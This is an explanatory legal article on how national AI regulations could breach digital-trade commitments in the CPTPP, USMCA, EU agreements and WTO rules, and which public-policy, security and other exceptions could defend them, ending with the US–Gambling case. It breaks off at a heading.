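# Public-policy exceptions in digital trade agreements as a defence for AI rules

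## How an AI rule could be challenged under a trade agreement

Many trade agreements now include a chapter on digital trade, or electronic commerce, in which governments promise not to restrict foreign software, data and online services in certain ways. A law on artificial intelligence (AI) can conflict with these promises because AI systems are software and usually reach users across borders. A government whose law breaks a promise may still defend the law under an exception. This is a clause that excuses the breach if the law serves an aim such as public order or the protection of life and health, without needless or discriminatory harm to trade.

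Three sets of agreements matter most for AI rules. The CPTPP is a trans-Pacific agreement of 2018 whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and, more recently, the United Kingdom. The USMCA, which Canadians call CUSMA, binds the United States, Mexico and Canada. The European Union has agreements with several partners. The exceptions in these agreements take much of their language from the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement from the 1990s.

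No trade panel, the group of adjudicators that decides such a dispute, appears to have ruled on an AI rule yet. *Chapter 31 Disputes*, the Office of the United States Trade Representative's list of disputes between the USMCA governments, contains cases about matters such as when a car counts as North American. Any forecast of how an AI case would end therefore rests on treaty text and on disputes about other subjects.

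### What governments have promised

Chapter 19 of the USMCA is among the strictest digital trade chapters. Its consolidated text, in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, contains at least four promises that an AI rule might break.

Lawyers raise the source-code clause, Article 19.16, most often in connection with AI. It forbids a government to demand access to the source code of software, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The clause covers only software that belongs to a "person of another party", meaning a citizen or company of another member country. A law that made developers hand over their code before releasing a product would directly conflict with this clause. It is much less clear whether the clause also covers model weights, the learned numbers that determine how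 an AI model behaves.

Article 19.11 bars governments from prohibiting or restricting the transfer of information across borders, including personal information, when a company from another member country needs the transfer for its business. An AI law could restrict such transfers by, for instance, requiring patients' records to stay in the country so that foreign developers cannot train models on them abroad. Article 19.12 bars governments from requiring companies to use local servers as a condition of doing business.

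Under Article 19.4, a government must treat digital products from another member country no less favourably than other "like" digital products. Computer programs count as digital products if they are made for commercial sale and can be transmitted electronically. Few AI laws single out foreign products by name. The harder case is a law that applies only to companies or models above a certain size, when nearly all of them are foreign. In a letter to the US Trade Representative, Senator Warren (2026) argued that many foreign technology laws are neutral rules of this kind, which affect mostly American companies because most of the largest companies are American. The Trump administration calls the same laws discriminatory. A panel would have to decide whether an unequal effect is enough to break the rule, and how alike the products above and below the size threshold are.

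Finally, an AI rule could be challenged under the commitments on services. A company that sells access to a model over the internet is arguably supplying a service, and Article 19.2 confirms that measures affecting electronic services also fall under the agreement's chapters on investment, cross-border services and finance. Those chapters contain their own duties of equal treatment. The services chapter also limits demands for a local presence, so a law requiring foreign developers to set up an office in the country could be open to challenge even if it did not regulate code or data. Under the USMCA, these duties apply to every service except those a government has reserved. Under the GATS, by contrast, the duties of market access and equal treatment apply only to the sectors a government chose to list, and governments wrote most of those lists decades before companies began selling access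 to chatbots.

Much AI regulation falls outside these commitments. A law that requires every developer, domestic or foreign, to publish a safety policy does not demand source code or block data transfers, and it need not treat any developer worse than another. It may well breach no commitment, in which case the government does not need an exception.

### The order of analysis

Panels address the questions in a dispute in a fixed order, with exceptions last. Suppose Canada required every chatbot developer to deposit its product's source code with a regulator before putting the product on sale, and the United States complained.

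The panel would first decide whether Chapter 19 covers the deposit requirement. The chapter applies to measures that affect trade by electronic means, and a sales condition for chatbots plainly affects such trade. However, the chapter does not apply to government procurement, so the complaint under this chapter would fail if Canada had imposed the deposit only on chatbots that its own ministries buy.

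The United States, as complainant, would then have to prove a breach of Article 19.16 by showing that the rule requires access to source code, that the code belongs to American persons, and that access is a condition of sale. All three elements look easy to prove in this example, but they would not be if the regulator had demanded test results instead of code.

The panel would then look for a limit inside the article itself. The regulator carve-out in Article 19.16 lets a regulator or court obtain code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", if there are safeguards to keep the code from leaking. A regulator's demand for one company's code after a serious accident would easily fall within this carve-out. A standing duty on every developer, before anything has gone wrong, fits it much less well, and Canada would probably lose on this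 point.

These inner limits differ from article to article. The limit in Article 19.11, on data transfers, covers measures necessary to achieve a "legitimate public policy objective", so a panel would already weigh necessity at this stage. Article 19.12, on the location of servers, has no inner limit.

Canada would turn only now to the general exceptions in Article 32.1, which apply the list of aims in Article XIV of the GATS to the digital chapter. It would have to show that the deposit serves one of those aims and passes the necessity test, which depends on how much the rule contributes to the aim, how much it restricts trade and whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. It would also have to satisfy the chapeau, the opening words of the exception, which rule out arbitrary discrimination and disguised protectionism. The three governments settled part of this argument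 in advance for online sex trafficking. An annex to Chapter 19 records their agreement that measures necessary to combat it, including a named American statute of 2017, are necessary to protect public morals, but the chapter contains no such agreement about AI.

The order matters in practice because the burden of proof shifts. The complainant must first prove a breach. If the respondent (the government defending its rule) then pleads a general exception, it must prove that the exception applies. A regulator has a much easier defence if its AI rule does not conflict with the agreement's commitments, or falls within a limit written into them, such as the carve-out for investigations, than if it has to prove the rule is necessary.

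### Who can bring a case

Only governments can bring disputes under these chapters. A company that objects to an AI law has to persuade a government to take up its complaint, and that government may have other priorities. Article 19.16 protects only software that belongs to a person of another party, so an American developer cannot use it against an American law.

| Whose AI rule | Who could complain | Under which agreement |
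|---|---|---|
| Canada's or Mexico's | The United States | USMCA |
| The United States', including its states' | Canada or Mexico | USMCA |
| Japan's, Australia's or the United Kingdom's | Another CPTPP member, so not the United States | CPTPP |
| The European Union's | The United States | WTO agreements only |
| The European Union's | A partner with digital trade terms of its own, such as Japan or the United Kingdom | That partner's agreement with the EU |

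All of these governments can also bring complaints under the WTO agreements. A company's corporate structure may affect which governments can complain. If an American company's Canadian subsidiary owned the software, Canada could arguably complain on its behalf under the CPTPP, but Canada would decide whether to do so.

The fourth row of the table matters because most of the best-known AI developers are American and the EU's AI Act is the best-known AI law. The United States did not join the CPTPP and has no digital trade agreement with the EU, so there is no source-code clause between them. An American complaint about the AI Act would have to rest on older WTO rules, chiefly the GATS and the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which governs technical requirements for goods. Soprana (2024), in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, examined the Act's bans on certain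 AI systems against both agreements and found potential for conflict, which does not mean the EU would lose a case. The finding concerns the bans, not the duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the EU could still defend itself against a GATS claim using the exceptions in Article XIV.

The USMCA's future is less certain than it was. The agreement required the three governments to hold a joint review on 1 July 2026. The United States refused to renew it in its present form, citing its "shortcomings" and American trade deficits with both neighbours, according to the official statement in WTAQ's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026). The refusal started a cycle of annual reviews, Van Dyk (2026) reported in *U.S. declines CUSMA renewal, cites deal's 'shortcomings'*. The USMCA stays in force until 2036 unless the governments extend it, according to CBS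 News' *U.S. says it won't extend key trade deal with Canada and Mexico* (2026). For now, Chapter 19 and its exceptions still bind all three countries, though a renegotiation could change the text and any of the three may withdraw on six months' notice.

### State laws under the USMCA

Much American AI law comes from the states, especially California. The states did not sign the USMCA, but under international law a national government is responsible for what its states and provinces do. Canada could therefore bring a complaint against the United States over a Californian statute, and the federal government would have to defend it, even if it opposed the statute.

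In American courts, by contrast, Section 102 of U.S. Congress' *United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement Implementation Act* (2020) lets only the United States bring a claim or raise a defence under the USMCA. A developer facing a fine under a Californian law cannot argue that the law breaches the agreement's source-code clause, and a Canadian company cannot sue to have the law set aside on that ground. The same applies to city and county rules, which the act counts as state law. Federal statutes are better protected still, because any USMCA provision that conflicts with a federal law has no effect in the American legal system.

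Only the federal government may sue to have a state law declared invalid for inconsistency with the USMCA, and section 102 does not require it to wait for a panel ruling. An administration hostile to state AI laws could use this power, but only against a law that is actually inconsistent with the agreement, such as one that demands the code of Canadian or Mexican software. A state law that merely burdens American developers would not be inconsistent with Article 19.16. The administration would also have to argue in public that an American law breaks an American treaty promise, and Canada or Mexico could then make the same argument before a panel.

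### If the defence fails

A panel can find that a law breaches the agreement but cannot repeal the law, so the governments largely negotiate what happens next. Under the USMCA, they have 45 days from the final report to resolve the dispute (Congressional Research Service, 2020). The panel may recommend a solution, but the governments can agree on their own terms, such as having the losing side amend its law or pay compensation. If they reach no agreement, the winning government may suspend benefits with an "equivalent effect" to the breach, typically by charging higher tariffs than the USMCA allows.

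The losing government can keep its AI rule if it is willing to accept the resulting trade penalties. These often fall on industries that had no part in the dispute, so a case about source code could lead to tariffs on farm produce or car parts. The company whose complaint prompted the case receives no damages. The threat of tariffs may be enough to make a small economy change its law if it sells much of its output to the winner, while a large economy can more easily resist.

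The last stage of a WTO dispute no longer works reliably. A panel report becomes binding only when the members adopt it, and a losing government can prevent adoption by filing an appeal. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear any since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. An appeal now leaves the case with no binding ruling and no authorized retaliation. The EU, Canada, Japan, China and several other members have agreed to send appeals between themselves to arbitration instead, but the United States has not joined them. If it won a panel ruling against the AI Act, the EU could block the ruling by appealing, and the United States could do the same with any ruling against it. The USMCA and the CPTPP have no appeal stage, so their panels avoid this problem, although they still draw on the Appellate Body's past decisions.

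### Tariff threats outside the agreements

A government with enough economic weight can bypass the panel. The United States usually does this through Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. When USTR (2026) opened a case about German drug prices, it described the test as whether a foreign practice is "unreasonable or discriminatory" and burdens or restricts American commerce. USTR may open an investigation on its own initiative. It must request consultations with the other government, and in the German case it also took written comments and scheduled a hearing. USTR itself then decides whether the practice meets the test. In November 2026, USTR (2026) found that the manufacturing policies of 14 economies did, and proposed action against them.

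Section 301 differs from the order of analysis above because the complainant is also the judge. The foreign government may explain that its rule protects children or prevents accidents, but it has no exception to plead, and no independent panel weighs the rule's contribution against the alternatives. It could bring a WTO case against the resulting tariffs, but the merits of the AI rule might never come up. The United States could also leave any loss unresolved by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which currently cannot hear appeals.

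So far the pressure has fallen mostly on general rules for digital platforms. On 24 July 2026, a day after the EU fined Google 890 million euros under its digital competition rules, President Trump announced a trade investigation in a social media post, predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and said that the penalties on American companies would be reversed (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). AI companies can be targets too. In a December 2025 post, USTR warned that American law permits fees or restrictions on foreign services and named the French model developer Mistral AI among European firms that enjoy free access to the American market (Accounting Today, *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*).

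Such pressure has also affected rules as they apply to AI. Warren, a Democrat and fierce critic of the policy, wrote that the administration paused trade talks with the United Kingdom in the spring of 2025, after reports that the British would apply their Online Safety Act to AI image generators. Her account of the motive relies on press reports. Later events are better documented. In January 2026 the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation under the act into X, whose chatbot Grok had produced sexualized images of real people, and the EU opened one under its Digital Services Act. Both governments had kept their laws, but they had to consider the risk of tariffs, which a sound legal defence does little to reduce. A trade agreement does not rule out such tariffs either. By November 2026, with the USMCA still in force, the United States was charging a 50% tariff on about $20 billion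 of Canadian goods, according to *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* (Mendoza, 2026).

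## What the exceptions say in the CPTPP, the USMCA and EU agreements

A government can rely only on the exceptions that its treaty applies to the commitment it has broken. General exceptions cover an entire chapter, but they excuse a rule only if it serves one of a few listed aims. The legitimate public policy objective exception has no such list, but it applies only to the articles that contain it, mainly those on data transfers. Neither the CPTPP nor the USMCA includes it in the source-code clause. A government that broke that clause would have to rely on the regulator carve-out, where there is one, or on the general exceptions.

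The EU words its exceptions differently, and the wording varies between its agreements. Its Trade and Cooperation Agreement with the United Kingdom has applied since January 2021. Its Economic Partnership Agreement with Japan took effect in 2019, and a protocol added rules on data flows in July 2024. Its digital trade agreement with Singapore has been in force since 1 February 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU–Singapore Digital Trade Agreement enters into force* (2026).

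| | CPTPP | USMCA | EU–UK | EU–Japan | EU–Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception for data-transfer rules | 14.11.3: legitimate public policy objective | 19.11.2: the same, with a stricter footnote | None in Article 201 | 8.81: legitimate public policy objective | 5.4: the same, with AI among the listed aims |
| Exception for server-location rules | 14.13.3: legitimate public policy objective | None in 19.12 | None in Article 201 | As for data transfers | As for data transfers |
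| Who may still demand source code | No general carve-out for regulators, but the clause covers only mass-market software | 19.16.2: regulators and courts, for a specific inquiry | 207: courts, competition authorities, online safety regulators | 8.73: courts and competition authorities, in limited cases | 11.3: regulators, courts and assessment bodies, before or after sale |
| Separate privacy exception | None | None | 202 | 8.81 | 6.11 |
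| General exceptions | 29.1.3 | 32.1.2 | 412 | 8.3 | 29 |
| Security exception | 29.2 | 32.2 | 415 | 1.5 | 30 |

Where an article has no exception of its own, the general and security exceptions in the last two rows still apply.

### Data transfers and server location

Article 14.11 of the CPTPP requires each government to allow companies from other members to transfer information across borders for their business. Article 14.11.3 permits a measure that breaks this duty to achieve a legitimate public policy objective, on two conditions. The government must not apply the measure in a way that amounts to arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade, and the measure must not restrict transfers more than the objective requires.

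Neither the CPTPP nor the USMCA defines a legitimate public policy objective. A respondent could cite an aim that the GATS does not list, such as keeping fabricated videos out of an election campaign, and a panel would probably accept it and consider whether the measure met the exception's conditions. The ban on discrimination in the data-transfer exceptions is slightly broader than the one in the GATS because it omits the words "between countries where like conditions prevail". A complainant could therefore more easily object to unequal treatment between companies or types of transfer.

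The USMCA's exception is stricter than the CPTPP's. Under Article 19.11.2, a measure must be "necessary" to achieve its objective and must restrict data transfers no more than is "necessary". The CPTPP doesn't use "necessary" in either place, and its use of "required" became an issue in a New Zealand inquiry.

The USMCA also adds a footnote with no counterpart in the CPTPP. A measure fails the conditions if it treats transfers differently "solely on the basis that they are cross-border" and thereby worsens the competitive position of another member's service suppliers. The blog post *More on Exceptions Language in Digital Trade Agreements* asks whether this footnote excludes any measure that the ordinary conditions would allow, but finds no answer. It also notes that the US–Japan Digital Trade Agreement contains almost the same wording.

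The *Canadian Statement on Implementation* (2020), Global Affairs Canada's official interpretation of the USMCA, describes the footnote as excluding measures that apply only to cross-border transfers and harm foreign suppliers' ability to compete. Suppose Canada barred hospitals from sending patients' records abroad to train AI models. The ban would apply only to cross-border transfers, and it would hurt American developers who train their models in the United States. On that description the ban would fail, as would most other restrictions on sending data abroad.

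The treaty's word "solely" allows a narrower reading. Canada could argue that it restricted the transfers because patients cannot enforce their rights in the receiving country, not solely because the records cross a border. The argument would be much more convincing if the law allowed transfers to countries with adequate protection. If it failed, Canada could still invoke the general exceptions, because the footnote limits only the exception in Article 19.11.2.

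The CPTPP and the USMCA both prohibit rules that require companies to use local servers. Article 14.13.3 of the CPTPP repeats the exception for legitimate public policy objectives, but Article 19.12 of the USMCA has no exception. A law that made developers keep health data on servers in the country and forbade them to send copies abroad would breach both Article 19.11 and Article 19.12 of the USMCA. The exception in Article 19.11.2 would excuse only the breach of Article 19.11. To keep the whole law, the government would have to satisfy the general exceptions, which Global Affairs Canada accepts can justify server-location rules.

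Some local storage rules don't need an exception. Both digital chapters exclude information that a government holds or processes, or that others hold or process on its behalf. A health ministry can therefore require a contractor to keep the ministry's own records in the country. Global Affairs Canada also reads Article 19.12 as allowing subsidies or tax credits that go only to companies with local servers, because companies without local servers can still do business in the country.

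### Source code

The source-code clauses of the CPTPP and the USMCA begin with nearly the same prohibition but differ in how much software they cover and what they still allow.

Article 14.17 of the CPTPP covers only mass-market software and products that contain it, and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. The chapter defines neither term. A chatbot app that millions of people download is presumably mass-market software, while a model adapted for a single bank probably is not. A government could demand the code of a system that controls a power grid without breaching the article. A general-purpose model that runs on the developer's servers is harder to classify, because millions of people may use it over the internet but nobody outside the company receives a copy of the software.

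Unlike the CPTPP clause, Article 19.16 of the USMCA also protects the source code of custom systems and critical infrastructure software. It also protects any "algorithm expressed in that source code", which the CPTPP clause does not mention. The chapter defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps taken to solve a problem or obtain a result. That definition fits a training procedure better than a table of model weights, though a complainant could argue that the weights and the code together make up the steps.

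The USMCA has the more useful exception for regulators. Article 19.16.2 lets a regulator or court order a company to preserve source code and hand it over for a specific inquiry, and a footnote adds that handing it over should not harm its status as a trade secret. The article may not cover routine audits, mainly because of the word "specific". It also provides for disclosure "to the regulatory body" and does not mention private auditors.

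Article 14.17 of the CPTPP allows terms about source code in commercially negotiated contracts, does not affect patent proceedings, and lets a government require changes to source code so that the software complies with the law. A regulator could therefore order a developer to fix a dangerous program, but the article does not expressly permit the regulator to read the source code.

This gap may be smaller than it looks. If a regulator asks for code after an accident involving a product already on the market, the request is arguably not a "condition" for sale or use and so does not breach the clause. The complainant would reply that if the maker must withdraw the product after refusing the request, the product was on sale subject to a condition. It could add that the USMCA's negotiators, who knew the earlier text, thought such requests needed an express carve-out. To be safe, a CPTPP government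 would have to write its investigation powers so that refusal leads to a fine rather than a sales ban, or be ready to defend them under the general exceptions.

### The three aims borrowed from the GATS

For digital trade, the general exceptions in the USMCA and the CPTPP incorporate only part of Article XIV of the GATS. Article 32.1.2 of the USMCA and Article 29.1.3 of the CPTPP, each in a chapter called *Exceptions and General Provisions*, make paragraphs (a), (b) and (c) of Article XIV part of the agreement *mutatis mutandis* (with the necessary changes). The full text of Article XIV is in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*.

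Paragraph (a) covers measures "necessary to protect public morals or to maintain public order". Under a footnote, a government may invoke public order only against a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. An AI rule against large-scale fraud or attacks on public services could meet that standard if the government had evidence of the threat, but a rule meant to make chatbots more polite would not. The footnote does not mention public morals, and the GATS sets no minimum level of danger for measures that protect them.

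Paragraph (b) covers measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health, which the CPTPP and the USMCA both say includes environmental measures. This paragraph is the natural defence for rules on medical AI, self-driving vehicles and models that could help someone make a biological weapon. The government would still have to show that its rule reduces the danger, and the case law on necessity determines how much proof panels expect.

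Paragraph (c) works differently, because it concerns the enforcement of other laws. It excuses a measure necessary to secure compliance with laws or regulations that are themselves consistent with the agreement. Article XIV gives three examples:

- laws against deceptive and fraudulent practices, or dealing with defaults on services contracts;
- laws protecting individuals' privacy in the processing of personal data, and the confidentiality of their records;
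- laws on safety.

The word "including" introduces these examples, so a government may also rely on other laws, plausibly including a statute against discrimination in hiring. If a regulator demanded the source code of a recruitment tool to check whether it rejected women unfairly, the government would describe the demand as a way of enforcing that statute. However, if an AI act contained only a duty to deposit source code, the government could not defend the deposit as necessary to secure compliance with the act. It would need a separate duty, consistent with the agreement, that the deposit helps to enforce.

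The CPTPP and the USMCA leave out paragraphs (d) and (e) of Article XIV, which concern taxation. This matters little here because both agreements have their own articles on tax. A bigger gap is that the general exceptions do not cover the chapters on investment or financial services. Article 32.1.2 of the USMCA applies them to the chapters on digital trade, cross-border services, telecommunications, the temporary entry of business people and state-owned enterprises. The CPTPP list omits the same two chapters.

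An AI rule that treated an American-owned company in Canada worse than its Canadian rivals could breach the USMCA's investment chapter. Canada could not defend against that claim by invoking public order under Article 32.1, so it would have to argue that there was no breach. The chapter leaves some room for this argument, because deciding whether two investors are in "like circumstances" includes asking whether the government distinguished between them on the basis of legitimate public welfare objectives. The chapter does not list which objectives qualify or expressly require the distinction to be necessary.

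### Does the chapeau come with them?

In the GATS, paragraphs (a) to (c) follow the chapeau, which bans unfair discrimination and disguised restrictions on trade. The CPTPP and the USMCA mention the three paragraphs but not the chapeau. Read literally, the two agreements would excuse a necessary measure even if the government applied it unfairly.

The same articles lend some support to the literal reading. For trade in goods, both agreements incorporate all of Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the older WTO agreement on goods, together with its interpretative notes, so the negotiators evidently knew how to incorporate a complete article. They also wrote bans on discrimination into other exceptions, including those for data transfers and for the rights of Indigenous peoples, so they could have written one here.

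But the three paragraphs are not complete sentences. "Necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health" does not create an exception by itself. The words that do, "nothing in this Agreement shall be construed to prevent", are in the chapeau, and the same sentence makes them subject to the ban on unfair discrimination. A panel has to import those words to give the paragraphs any effect, and it is hard to see why it would then leave out the condition.

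The drafting of the two agreements suggests that the wording was not chosen very deliberately. The main text imports "paragraphs (a), (b), and (c)" for several chapters, including the one on state-owned enterprises, but a footnote about that chapter describes the imported text as "Article XIV of GATS (including its footnotes)". The paragraphs may be shorthand for the whole article. Otherwise, state-owned enterprises face a stricter test than everyone else, and neither agreement gives a reason for that. Global Affairs Canada refers to "the applicable general exceptions in the GATS", which fits either reading.

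No panel appears to have decided whether the chapeau and the public order footnote apply. The better view is that the chapeau does, and that the footnote applies along with paragraph (a), to which it belongs. A government drafting an AI law would be unwise to assume otherwise. The question would matter most where the law itself is sound but the regulator applies it unevenly, for instance by ordering tests of every American model and overlooking similar Canadian ones. Such a law might pass the necessity test and still fail under the chapeau.

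The EU's agreements avoid the problem because those with the United Kingdom and Japan set out the whole exception, including the chapeau, and the one with Singapore incorporates complete articles from an earlier free trade agreement. The UK and Japan texts also add public security to public morals and public order in paragraph (a).

### How the EU agreements differ

EU agreements prohibit a list of specific restrictions on data transfers rather than promising to allow transfers in general. Governments may not, for example, require companies to store data locally, process it on local or locally certified equipment, or keep it out of the other party's territory. The same article therefore covers both data transfers and server location. A restriction that is not on the list does not breach the article, so the government needs no exception for it.

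The exceptions for listed restrictions have become more explicit across the three agreements. Article 201 of the agreement with the United Kingdom has no exception for legitimate public policy objectives, so outside privacy, a government that required local storage would have to rely on the general exceptions in Article 412. The Japan protocol introduced such an exception, and the Singapore agreement has one in Article 5.4.

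The Singapore text, published as the Official Journal of the European Union's *Agreement on digital trade* (2026), goes further on AI than either the CPTPP or the USMCA. A footnote to Article 5.4 lists permitted objectives. Besides familiar aims such as public order and health, it includes online safety, cybersecurity, protection against disinformation and "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence". It also allows comparable objectives, taking into account changes in digital technologies. If Singapore challenged an AI-related data rule, the EU would not have to argue that AI safety is a legitimate aim, but it would still have to show that the rule was not arbitrary or a disguised restriction on trade, and that it restricted transfers no more than necessary.

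The Singapore agreement gives parties much more freedom to regulate privacy. Under Article 6.11, nothing in the agreement prevents a party from adopting measures under its data protection framework "that it deems appropriate", including rules on cross-border transfers, provided its law has instruments that enable transfers under conditions of general application. The EU's data protection law has such instruments, for example standard contract terms that any company can use to send personal data abroad. A party must tell the other about its measures, but it does not have to prove that they are necessary or that no less restrictive alternative exists.

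Article 202 of the agreement with the United Kingdom and a similar clause in the Japan protocol also have no necessity test, though they do not include the words "deems appropriate". By contrast, Article 19.8 of the USMCA records the three governments' view that restrictions on flows of personal information should be "necessary and proportionate to the risks presented". An EU rule on the use of personal data to train models would be fairly safe from a British or Singaporean complaint if it formed part of data protection law and left companies a workable way to transfer the data. The privacy clause would not protect a rule on industrial data or on the capabilities of a model.

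The EU's prohibition on demanding source code is sometimes broader, and its carve-outs have grown. Article 8.73 of the Japan agreement forbids such demands whether or not they are a condition of import or sale, so it also covers a demand made during an investigation. It has carve-outs for courts, tribunals and competition authorities to remedy violations of competition law, and for the enforcement of intellectual property rights, but none for a safety regulator. The article confirms that the general exceptions, the security exception and the exception for financial stability remain available, but an AI regulator that wanted a Japanese developer's code would have to prove that its demand was necessary.

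The United Kingdom agreement's prohibition is equally broad, but Article 207 exempts regulators acting under laws that protect public safety with regard to users online, subject to safeguards against disclosure. This exception would plainly help a regulator examining a chatbot that encouraged users to harm themselves. It is less clear whether it covers an AI system that screens loan applications or runs factory equipment.

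In its agreement with Singapore, the EU returned to the narrower prohibition and accepted the widest carve-out of the five agreements. Article 11.3 preserves the right of regulatory authorities, law enforcement, courts and conformity assessment bodies to demand source code, before or after the software goes on sale, for investigations, inspections, examinations, enforcement or judicial proceedings. Conformity assessment bodies include private organizations that exercise powers delegated by a government. The purpose must be to secure compliance with laws that pursue legitimate public policy objectives, and a footnote carries over the list of objectives that includes safe and trustworthy AI. The carve-out requires safeguards against unauthorized disclosure, but it does not require access to be "necessary". The next subparagraph, on opening digital markets to competition, requires access to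 be necessary, proportionate and targeted.

Article 8 of the Singapore agreement, which may also matter for AI, forbids a party to require prior authorization solely because a service is provided online. A footnote confirms that a party may still require authorization on other policy grounds, so a licence for high-risk models would not breach the article merely because customers use the models over the internet.

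The EU agreements also reaffirm a "right to regulate". Article 3 of the Singapore agreement lists health, safety, consumer protection and privacy among the aims of regulation, and Article 198 of the United Kingdom agreement has a similar list. These articles lack the words that would excuse a breach, but they are likely to be used in interpretation. If a carve-out can be read broadly or narrowly, the respondent can cite the right to regulate to support the broad reading. The USMCA has comparable language in its preamble.

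### Settling necessity in advance

Governments can also agree on the outcome of the necessity test before anyone brings a case. The three USMCA governments did this in Annex 19-A for Article 19.17, which protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. They wanted to keep laws that make platforms liable for sex trafficking. The annex confirms that the general exceptions apply to Article 19.17. In it, the governments also agree that a measure counts as necessary to protect public morals if it is needed to combat online sex trafficking, child sexual exploitation or prostitution.

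The annex names the American *Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act* and the relevant provisions of Mexico's general law on human trafficking. The agreement leaves a complainant very little room to argue that these laws fail the necessity test. For a law that the annex does not name, the government would still have to show that the law was necessary to combat trafficking, and the annex would then supply the link to public morals. The annex does not exempt either kind of law from the chapeau, if the chapeau applies.

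The same annex also uses a different technique. The governments agreed that two articles of Mexico's telecommunications law, as they stood when the USMCA took effect, do not breach one paragraph of Article 19.17. They also agreed that a panel must presume that rules made under those articles, and consistent with them, do not breach it either. Mexico therefore needs no exception for these articles or rules. But the protection covers a fixed version of the law, so it might not extend to the new text if Mexico's legislature rewrote the articles.

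Either technique would work for AI. Canada, Mexico and the United States could name their statutes on frontier models and agree that these are necessary to protect life and health, or agree that a certain type of audit does not breach Article 19.16. AI laws change quickly, so the governments would have to decide whether the agreement also covered later amendments. The EU and Singapore agreed only that safe and trustworthy AI is a legitimate objective, leaving open whether each measure is necessary to achieve it.

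### Security and other exceptions that defer to governments

The security exceptions in Article 32.2 of the USMCA and Article 29.2 of the CPTPP allow a government to apply measures "that it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests or to fulfil its obligations on international peace and security. Because of the words "it considers", the government judges necessity, whereas a panel does so under the general exceptions. A government may also withhold information if it determines that disclosure would be contrary to its essential security interests. The security exceptions cover the whole of each agreement, including the investment chapters that the general exceptions omit, and they have no chapeau.

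The WTO's version, Article XIV *bis* of the GATS, is narrower. It also contains the words "it considers necessary", but ties them to particular circumstances: nuclear materials, services that supply a military establishment, and war or another emergency in international relations. The EU's agreements with the United Kingdom and Japan contain similar lists. In 2019, a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia about goods in transit held that adjudicators can review whether the listed circumstances exist. The United States has long maintained that adjudicators cannot review a government's invocation of security.

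Without a list, a CPTPP or USMCA panel has less to examine. Global Affairs Canada says the USMCA's exception is broader than the WTO's, but that another government could still go to a panel to challenge the grounds for invoking it. On that view, the panel could at least examine whether the government was acting in good faith and whether the interest it named was an essential security interest. A rule to stop foreign spies from stealing a frontier model's weights would be easy to defend on this basis, but a duty to label AI-generated advertisements would not be. A government that invoked security for the labelling duty would also encourage others to do the same for their own consumer rules.

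Two exceptions for Indigenous peoples also defer to the government's judgement. Article 29.6 of the CPTPP lets New Zealand adopt measures it "deems necessary" to treat Māori more favourably, including to fulfil its obligations under the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. Article 32.5 of the USMCA covers measures that any of the three governments deems necessary to fulfil its legal obligations to Indigenous peoples. Both forbid arbitrary or unjustified discrimination and disguised restrictions on trade. They could support rules on the use of Indigenous languages or cultural records to train AI models. The USMCA exception applies only where a government already has a legal obligation, while New Zealand's also covers measures that the Treaty of Waitangi does not require.

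Canada has a further exception for its cultural industries, which include publishing, film, music and broadcasting. Under Article 32.6 of the USMCA, almost none of the agreement applies to Canadian measures concerning these industries, and Canada does not have to prove that the measures are necessary. A rule requiring AI companies to pay Canadian publishers for training data might qualify, though the United States could argue that it regulates AI companies rather than publishers. If the exception covered a rule that would otherwise have broken the agreement, the United States could still respond with a measure "of equivalent commercial effect", such as a tariff, without first winning a case.

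## US–Gambling: the necessity and discrimination tests in full

In March 2003, Antigua and Barbuda complained to the WTO that American law kept its online betting companies out of the American market. The United States replied that its laws protected public morals and public order. *US–Gambling* was the Appellate Body's first decision on the general exceptions in the GATS and its first on public morals under any WTO agreement. The Appellate Body's report, published as the WTO's *United States* (2005), explains the tests in more detail than the treaty does. The United States convinced the Appellate Body that its laws were necessary, but it lost because it could not show that they applied equally to American companies taking bets on horse races.

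A panel hearing an AI case under the CPTPP or the USMCA would probably start from US–Gambling, because both agreements incorporate the paragraphs of Article XIV that the United States relied on.

### The promise and the breach

Antigua's case ultimately concerned three federal laws. The Wire Act makes it a crime for a betting business to transmit bets by wire across state or national borders. The Travel Act punishes people who use the mail or another interstate facility to carry on a gambling business that state law prohibits. The Illegal Gambling Business Act punishes those who run or finance larger gambling businesses in violation of state law. None of them distinguishes between American and foreign suppliers.

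In its GATS list of commitments, the United States had promised full market access for "other recreational services (except sporting)". According to ASIL's *WTO Condemnation of U.S. Ban on Internet Gambling*, it argued that "sporting" covered gambling and that it was unlikely to have promised foreigners a market that was closed to Americans. The panel and the Appellate Body both read the promise as including gambling. The Appellate Body also held that a ban on remote supply amounts to a quota of zero, even if the law contains no numbers. Article XVI of the GATS forbids such quotas in sectors where a government has promised full access.

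In *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, Irwin and Weiler (2008) considered the decision important mostly for its treatment of market access. The same reasoning could apply to a ban on a type of AI service, such as software that predicts people's emotions. If the government had opened the service's sector without limits, the ban could break its promise of market access even though it also bound domestic companies, and the government would then need an exception.

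Antigua had also challenged several state laws and what it called a "total prohibition" on foreign gambling services. The Appellate Body held that a complainant cannot challenge the combined effect of many laws as if it were a separate measure. It also set aside the panel's findings on the state laws because Antigua had not properly made its case against them. A government challenging another country's whole approach to AI would likewise have to name particular laws and show how each broke a commitment.

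### Public morals and public order

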